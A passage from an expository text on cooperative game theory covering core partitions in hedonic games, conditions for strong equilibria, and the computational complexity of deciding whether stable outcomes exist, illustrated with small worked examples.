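Any game with a core partition meets the condition. No group blocks the partition, so every group has at least one member who would not gain from forming it. The pivotal players are these members. In a balanced family, every player is pivotal in some group, and the core partition is at least as good for them as that group. The same partition therefore meets the requirement for every balanced family.

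A proof of the other direction uses a lemma that Herbert Scarf published in 1967. The lemma provides a balanced family such that every coalition T has a member who likes each of their groups in the family at least as much as T. By the condition, there is a partition in which every player is at least as well off as in one of their groups in the family. Every T therefore has a member who does not gain from it, so the partition is in the core.

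Bogomolnaia and Jackson used an earlier condition, ordinal balance, in which all members of every group are pivotal. This condition is sufficient but not necessary for a core partition. Suppose three players can form only pairs, with weights 3 for ab, 2 for bc and 1 for ac. If everyone is pivotal, the three pairs form a balanced family with weight ½ on each. The test then requires a partition in which all three players have a partner, which is impossible. Now suppose instead that both players are pivotal in ab, only b is pivotal in bc, and only a is pivotal in ac. Player c is then pivotal only when alone, so every balanced family contains {c}. The partition {a,b}, {c} passes the test for all of these families. Pairing the heaviest link first produces this same partition, which is in the core.

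Like the potential that counts improvement paths, pivotal balance is more useful for understanding existence than for finding stable partitions, because the natural way to choose the pivotal players is to start from a core partition. Iehlé's earlier working paper, *The core-partition of hedonic games*, uses pivotal balance to unify several sufficient conditions. For example, in a game with the top-coalition property, the pivotal players of a group can be the members the procedure sets aside first.

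### When players care about other groups

Hedonic games cannot describe a sports club that cares about its rivals' strength, or a party that cares about its opponents' alliances. Bonifacio, Fonseca-Mairena and Neme (2025), in *Coalitional stability under myopic expectations and externalities*, study games in which players rank whole partitions. Deviators may regroup among themselves. They assume that the players they abandon end up alone and that all other groups stay as they are. A deviation counts if no deviator loses and at least one gains.

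Bonifacio and colleagues look for a collection of partitions that all players rank above every other partition. The collection is effective if, for any two partitions π and π′ in it, π contains a group whose members all prefer π to π′ and would all be in different groups under π′. They prove that the core then consists of exactly these partitions.

All players can move together from any partition outside the collection to one in it, and all gain. Deviators would not move from a partition π in the collection to one outside it, because they would lose. They also cannot move from π to another partition π′ in the collection. Some group in π consists entirely of players who prefer π to π′, so none of them takes part in the deviation. By assumption, this group then stays as it is, but under π′ its members would have to be in different groups.

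For example, suppose a town needs one ferry service, which players 1 and 2 or players 3 and 4 can run together. Everybody prefers one service to none or two, and each pair would rather run the service itself. The two partitions with one service form an effective collection, so both are in the core. If players 1 and 2 run the ferry, players 3 and 4 will not start a second one. In a hedonic game, players 3 and 4 could not take the existing service into account, because their ranking of the pair {3,4} could not depend on what players 1 and 2 do.

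Bonifacio and colleagues also consider players who care about their own group first and use the other groups only to break ties. In these games, a stable partition exists if and only if one exists when players ignore the other groups. The top-coalition property and other conditions that guarantee a stable partition in hedonic games therefore guarantee one here too.

### From core partitions to strong equilibria

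The top-coalition property does not guarantee a strong equilibrium. *On the Nash Stability in Hedonic Coalition Formation Games* (Hasan, Gorce and Altman, 2014) gives a four-player example in which no partition is Nash stable. The players share gains equally, so they all rank groups in the same way. Each member of a pair with player 1 gains between 0.43 and 0.45. Each member of a trio with player 1 gains between 0.08 and 0.093, and all other groups of two or more make their members worse off than being alone. The best pair, {1,3}, forms first, and players 2 and 4 stay alone. This is a core partition, but player 2 would gain by joining the pair. If player 1 is in a trio, player 1 would rather leave and form a pair with the remaining player.

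Karakaya's weak top-choice property closes this gap. In essence, it requires a partition in which every group is a weak top coalition of the whole set of players, and not only of those still available when it forms. Such a partition is a strong equilibrium:

1. Players in the first tier of each group already have their favourite group, so they do not move.
2. A player in the second tier prefers another group only if it includes somebody from the first tier of their own group. That person is not moving, so the player would have to stay with them and cannot reach such a group by leaving.
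3. The same reasoning applies to every later tier.

The three-player game with weights 2, 2 and −1 has this property, as does a game with several such trios in which players dislike everyone outside their own trio. The four-player game in which players gain by swapping partners does not have it. In the partition {1,2}, {3,4}, for example, player 2 prefers {2,3} to {1,2}, and {2,3} does not include player 1.

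Aziz and Brandl give a different condition, based on an idea Alcalde and Revilla proposed for forming research teams. Players have top responsive preferences if they judge each group by their favourite subgroup within it, which must be unique. If two groups have the same favourite subgroup and one group contains the other, players prefer the smaller one. Friends-first games are an example, since a player's favourite subgroup consists of the player and all their friends in the group.

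A cycle in players' favourite companions need not prevent a core partition under these preferences. Suppose players care about the best companion in their group, and prefer the smaller of two groups with the same best companion. Player 1 likes 2 best, 2 likes 3 best, and 3 likes 1 best. Each would prefer to be in a pair with their favourite, but the favourite would refuse because they want somebody else. The group of three gives every player their favourite companion, and no smaller group can do this for all its members, so none would break away.

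In each round of Alcalde and Revilla's Top Covering Algorithm, each remaining player points to the other members of their favourite group among the players still available. The algorithm picks a player from whom the fewest others can be reached by following the arrows, groups that player with everyone reached, and repeats with the rest. Dimitrov and Sung showed that the resulting partition is in the strict core.

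To guarantee a strong equilibrium, Aziz and Brandl add mutuality, which requires that if i belongs to j's favourite subgroup within a set of players, j also belongs to i's favourite subgroup within that set. They prove that the algorithm then produces a super strong equilibrium. Under mutuality, every arrow runs both ways, so the arrows can be treated as undirected links, and the groups are the connected components of the resulting graph. Each player is grouped with their entire favourite subgroup, so the earlier proof for friends-first games with mutual friendship also applies here, with linked players in place of friends.

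The guarantee fails without mutuality, for example when player 4 regards player 1 as a friend but player 1 does not want to be with player 4. Aziz and Brandl suggest looking for natural restrictions that would make games based on the best companion satisfy mutuality. Such a restriction would have to let players prefer being alone to some companions. Otherwise, each of any three players has exactly one favourite among the other two, and three players cannot all be in mutual pairs.

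Aziz and Brandl prove a similar theorem for cautious players, such as those in enemies-first games. These players judge a group by the worst subgroup it contains and, when two groups have the same worst subgroup, never prefer the smaller group. A strong equilibrium exists if the worst subgroup is always unique and a corresponding form of mutuality holds. As in enemies-first games, the equilibrium need not be super strong.

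## Deciding whether a stable outcome exists, and settling for less

If no theorem guarantees that a game has a stable outcome, we have to examine the game itself, either to check whether a particular outcome is stable or to decide whether any stable outcome exists. Trying every possibility soon becomes impractical as the number of players grows. If 100 players each choose between two colours, there are about 10³⁰ outcomes, and about as many coalitions that might upset any one of them.

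### Checking for a strong equilibrium

In coordination games on graphs, Rahn and Schäfer need to consider only connected groups of players who all move to the same colour, as in the earlier proof for trees. Players who deviate elsewhere in the graph or to other colours add nothing to the group's payoffs.

A simple pruning procedure then finds any profitable deviation to a given colour x:

1. Start with all the players who could choose x but have not.
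2. Suppose they all switch to x, and remove anyone who would not gain.
3. The others now have fewer companions at x, so check them again. Continue until there is nobody left to remove.

Any players who remain can profitably deviate together to colour x. If nobody remains for any colour, the outcome is a strong equilibrium. The procedure cannot miss a profitable coalition, because while all its members are present, each gains from moving to x and so is not removed.

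In one outcome of the earlier eight-player game, players 2, 3, 4 and 5 choose b and players 1, 6, 7 and 8 choose a. For colour a, the procedure starts with players 2 and 3 and removes both, since each would drop from 2 to 1. For b, it starts with player 8 and removes that player, who would drop from 3 to 2. For c, it starts with players 1, 4, 5, 6 and 7 and removes nobody, so these five form a coalition that breaks up the outcome. The procedure finds this coalition in three short searches, although there are 255 possible coalitions.

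Checking for a k-equilibrium can be harder. Pruning finds the largest coalition that can gain at x, but we now need to know whether a coalition of at most k players can. If k is fixed, such as at 3, a computer can test every coalition of up to k players. If k can be any number, Apt and colleagues prove that the problem is co-NP-complete, even when all links have weight 1. The problem is in co-NP because a profitable deviation is evidence for a "no" answer and can be checked quickly. Co-NP-complete problems, like NP-complete ones, have no known fast algorithm.

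The proof uses the game with private colours and k − 2 followers for each player, but lets the links among the players form any graph. A coalition of at most k players can then gain by switching to the common colour only if each member is linked to k − 1 others in it, so the coalition must be a clique of k players. Checking whether the private colours form a k-equilibrium therefore means deciding whether the graph has such a clique, which is a well-known hard problem.

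Apt and colleagues show how to find the smallest profitable coalition on a colour forest quickly, by working inwards from the outermost players. Every deviation on a colour forest raises Φ, so repeating the search soon leads to a strong equilibrium. They also give fast algorithms for finding one on pseudoforests and colour-complete graphs.

### Deciding whether a strong equilibrium exists

Rahn and Schäfer prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether a coordination game with weighted links has a strong equilibrium, or a k-equilibrium for any fixed k of 2 or more. The strong equilibrium problem is in NP because one can check in polynomial time whether a given outcome is a strong equilibrium.

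The hardness proof attaches copies of the unstable triangle to an arbitrary graph. Each player in the graph can pair up with a neighbour for a payoff of 4, or match a corner of one triangle for a payoff of 3, stabilising that triangle. A stable outcome needs enough unpaired players to stabilise all the triangles, but no two of them can be neighbours, since they would then pair up with each other. Deciding whether such a pairing exists is NP-complete. The construction requires unequal weights, so it does not show how hard the problem is when all weights are equal.

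With one-way links, even deciding whether a Nash equilibrium exists is NP-complete, according to Apt and colleagues. In general games where players may randomise, deciding whether a strong equilibrium exists is NP-complete even with two players, a result that Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2026), in *Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation*, credit to Conitzer and Sandholm. With three players, the problem is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers, according to a result by Berthelsen and Hansen listed in *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024).

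### Why the core is harder

Pruning does not work in hedonic games with negative weights, because removing one player can make a coalition more attractive to the others. Checking whether a partition is in the core of an additively separable game is co-NP-complete.

Hanaka, Köhler and Lampis (2024), in *Core Stability in Additively Separable Hedonic Games of Low Treewidth*, show how little it takes to make checking hard. Suppose we have some whole numbers that add up to s, and want to know whether a selection of them adds up to exactly s/2. This is NP-complete if the numbers can be very large. We can turn it into a game with these symmetric weights, where ε is a tiny positive number:

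| Pair | Weight |
|---|---|
| x and y | s + ε |
| x and x's partner | 3s/2 |
| y and y's partner | s/2 |
| x and the player for number a | a + ε |
| y and the player for number a | −a |

At first, x and y are with their partners, and the number players are alone. The partners already have their highest possible payoffs, and x can do better only with y. A blocking coalition must therefore consist of x, y and some number players, whose numbers add up to t. Each number player gains ε. Player x gets slightly more than s + t, which is an improvement only if t is at least s/2. Player y gets s + ε − t, which is an improvement only if t is at most s/2. So a blocking coalition exists exactly when some of the numbers add up to s/2.

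Deciding whether a core partition exists is harder still. NP consists of questions of the form "is there an X that passes a quick test?" The core question is whether there is a partition that no coalition blocks, and even a correct guess is hard to confirm. Questions of the form "is there an X such that every Y passes a quick test?" make up the class Σ₂ᵖ. Woeginger proved that core existence in additively separable games is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, meaning it is as hard as any question in this class.

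Peters (2015), in *Precise Complexity of the Core in Dichotomous and Additive Hedonic Games*, extends this to the strict core. The result holds even if weights are symmetric and each player has non-zero weights with at most ten others. The proof starts from the problem of deciding whether one group of variables in a logical formula can be set so that the formula is true however a second group is set. In the corresponding game, a partition sets the first group, and a coalition can block the partition if some setting of the second group makes the formula false. Peters notes that modern software solves many practical cases of NP-complete problems, but that finding a core partition would probably require running it exponentially many times.

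Many hard problems become easy on graphs of low treewidth, which resemble trees. Hanaka and colleagues find that low treewidth helps surprisingly little with the core. Checking a partition is quick on trees but already hard in the game with x and y, where every link includes one of just two players. Deciding whether a core stable partition exists remains Σ₂ᵖ-complete on graphs where a fixed number of players cover all the links in this way.

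If the treewidth is low and each player has few links, an algorithm can decide whether a stable outcome exists. Its running time is doubly exponential in these two quantities, meaning they appear in the exponent of an exponent. Under a standard assumption about how slow algorithms for logical problems must be, no algorithm can be much faster.

### Considering only small blocking coalitions

Demeulemeester and Peters show that, with symmetric weights, the earlier method of pairing players by their heaviest positive links always produces a partition that no single player or pair blocks. Hanaka and colleagues prove that deciding whether an unblocked partition exists is NP-complete when blocking coalitions can have up to three players, or up to any larger fixed number.

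If no pair blocks a partition, there is also a limit on what larger coalitions can gain. Let p be the highest current payoff among the m members of a coalition. No link between two members can have a weight above p, since both would then gain by leaving as a pair. The member with payoff p can therefore get at most (m − 1)p in the coalition. So ten players cannot all raise their payoffs by more than a factor of nine. Demeulemeester and Peters show that this factor falls to five if no coalition of up to three players blocks, and to three if no coalition of up to four does.

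### Ignoring gains below a factor of two

We can ignore small gains, as with the core of fractional games. An outcome is an α-approximate strong equilibrium if no coalition can raise every member's payoff by more than a factor of α.

Rahn and Schäfer prove that every coordination game with symmetric, non-negative weights has a 2-approximate strong equilibrium, whatever the players' lists and bonuses. The reason is that social welfare rises whenever all the deviators more than double their payoffs:

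1. Let P be the deviators' total payoff before they move. Since each of them more than doubles their payoff, their total gain is more than P.
2. The other players can lose only through links on which they matched a deviator. Those links paid the deviators the same amounts, so the other players lose at most P in total.
3. The deviators therefore gain more than the others lose.

Welfare is thus a coalitional potential for these deviations, so any sequence of them must end. The resulting outcome has at least a quarter of the highest possible welfare.

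Smaller gains allow cycles, as mentioned earlier. In Rahn and Schäfer's example, each player supports either themselves or someone else. Two players earn something from each other only if both support the same one of them, and the amount depends on which one. With five players, one step of the cycle looks like this:

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A supports A, the others support E | 0 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 14 |
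| E supports E, the others support D | 2 | 4 | 8 | 14 | 0 |

Players A to D all gain by switching to D. Player D gains the least in proportion, going from 8 to 14, a factor of 1.75. Next, everyone except D switches to C, and so on around the circle. With more players, the smallest factor gets as close to 2 as we like.

A game with such a cycle may still have a stable outcome. This example also requires links whose value depends on the colour. For ordinary coordination games, the triangle shows that an α-approximate strong equilibrium may not exist if α is below about 1.618. It appears to be an open question whether one always exists for α between 1.618 and 2. In 2020, Kleer and Schäfer still reported a guarantee only for α of 2 or more.

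With one-way links and limited lists, no approximation factor is large enough to guarantee an approximately stable outcome. For example, if we raise the link weights in the one-way triangle from 2 to 100, then in every outcome some player can multiply their payoff by at least 100 by moving alone.

The guarantee returns if everyone can choose every colour. Anshelevich and Sekar show that a 2-approximate strong equilibrium then exists even if links benefit the two sides unequally. Everyone starts at the same colour. Players who would gain by leaving do so one at a time, each choosing the best other colour, and nobody moves twice. Suppose that a coalition then moves together to some colour x:

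- If no member has ever left the starting colour, consider any one of them. Moving to x alone would not have been an improvement, and the other members were already this player's companions. Each of these two sources is worth at most the player's current payoff, so the payoff at most doubles.
- Otherwise, consider the member who left first. The other members were all still at the starting colour then, as was anyone who has joined x since. Their company is worth no more than the payoff this player gave up by leaving. Whatever else x offers was already available when the player chose a different colour. So this player's payoff at most doubles too.

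If x is the starting colour, the member who left first gets no more than they gave up.

### Ignoring deviations that would not last

Bernheim and colleagues introduced coalition-proof equilibrium in 1987. Under this concept, a joint deviation counts only if no deviator or smaller group of deviators would then want to deviate again in a way that also counts under this rule. Mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma is coalition-proof because if both players switched to cooperation, each would then want to defect.

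Every strong equilibrium is also coalition-proof, as *The Computational Complexity of Variational Inequalities and Applications in Game Theory* (2024) points out, because it withstands all deviations, not just those that would last. But a coalition-proof equilibrium may not exist either. In the triangle game, a pair can break any Nash equilibrium by moving to a colour they share, and neither member then has a reason to go back. Liu and colleagues show that three-player games can lack a coalition-proof equilibrium even if a lottery coordinates the players' choices.

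### Limiting which coalitions can form

Some players may be unable to coordinate because they do not know or trust each other. This alone can create a stable outcome. In the triangle game, if v₀ and v₁ could not act together, the outcome in which v₀ and v₂ share z and v₁ chooses y would be stable.

Caskurlu, Ekici and Kizilkaya (2019), in *On Existence of Equilibrium Under Social Coalition Structures*, study such limits in games where each player picks one resource, which costs more as more players pick it. Because every Nash equilibrium of these games is strong, as shown earlier, they use the stricter test of super strong equilibrium, which also rules out deviations where some members gain and the others are no worse off.

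Suppose three shoppers choose between two equally fast checkouts. Two of them must share a queue. If one of these two switches, that shopper waits as long as before, while the one left behind waits less. So these two can always deviate together, and no outcome is stable. But if the shoppers stand in the order A, B, C and only neighbours can coordinate, the outcome where A and C share a queue is stable.

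The table shows when a stable outcome always exists. It includes earlier results by Feldman and Tennenholtz and by Anshelevich and colleagues.

| Coalitions that can form | Any resources | Two resources | Identical resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate groups that do not overlap | yes | yes | yes |
| Nested groups, like departments within a university | no | yes | yes |
| Neighbours on a line | no | no | yes |
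| Everyone within some distance of a central member | no | no | no |

### Minimising the average gain

Liu and colleagues accept that some coalition may always be able to gain, and try to make the largest gain as small as possible. A lottery selects a strategy for every player. For each coalition and each joint choice its members could make instead, they calculate the members' average gain. A minimum average-strong equilibrium is a lottery that minimizes the largest of these averages. Such a lottery always exists, because the largest average varies continuously with the lottery's probabilities and the set of possible lotteries is compact.

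In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, the players might leave the choice between mutual cooperation and mutual defection to a lottery:

| Chance of mutual cooperation | Gain if one player always defects | Average gain if both always cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

The middle row is a minimum average-strong equilibrium, since changing the chance in either direction increases one of the gains. However, it is not even a Nash equilibrium, because each player could still gain 2/3 by defecting. The players also need someone to run the lottery, and the calculation assumes that deviators commit to their choices before they know the lottery's result.

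Because the method averages gains, it also counts deviations in which some members of the coalition lose, provided that the others gain more. This makes sense if the winners can compensate the losers, but it means that the method can pass over a strong equilibrium. The earlier path of three players, for example, has two strong equilibria. In each, the middle player and the unmatched player would gain ½ on average by switching to the other outcome. Tossing a coin between the two outcomes reduces the largest average gain to ¼, so the method selects the coin toss.

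A version closer to strong equilibrium uses the smallest gain in each coalition instead of the average. Liu and colleagues prove that even approximating its solution is NP-hard, including in games with relatively few outcomes. The version with averages is also NP-hard in general, even if only single players can deviate. Their algorithm for the version with averages is efficient when the graph of who affects whose payoffs has low treewidth. Its running time grows exponentially with the treewidth, which they show is unavoidable under a standard assumption.
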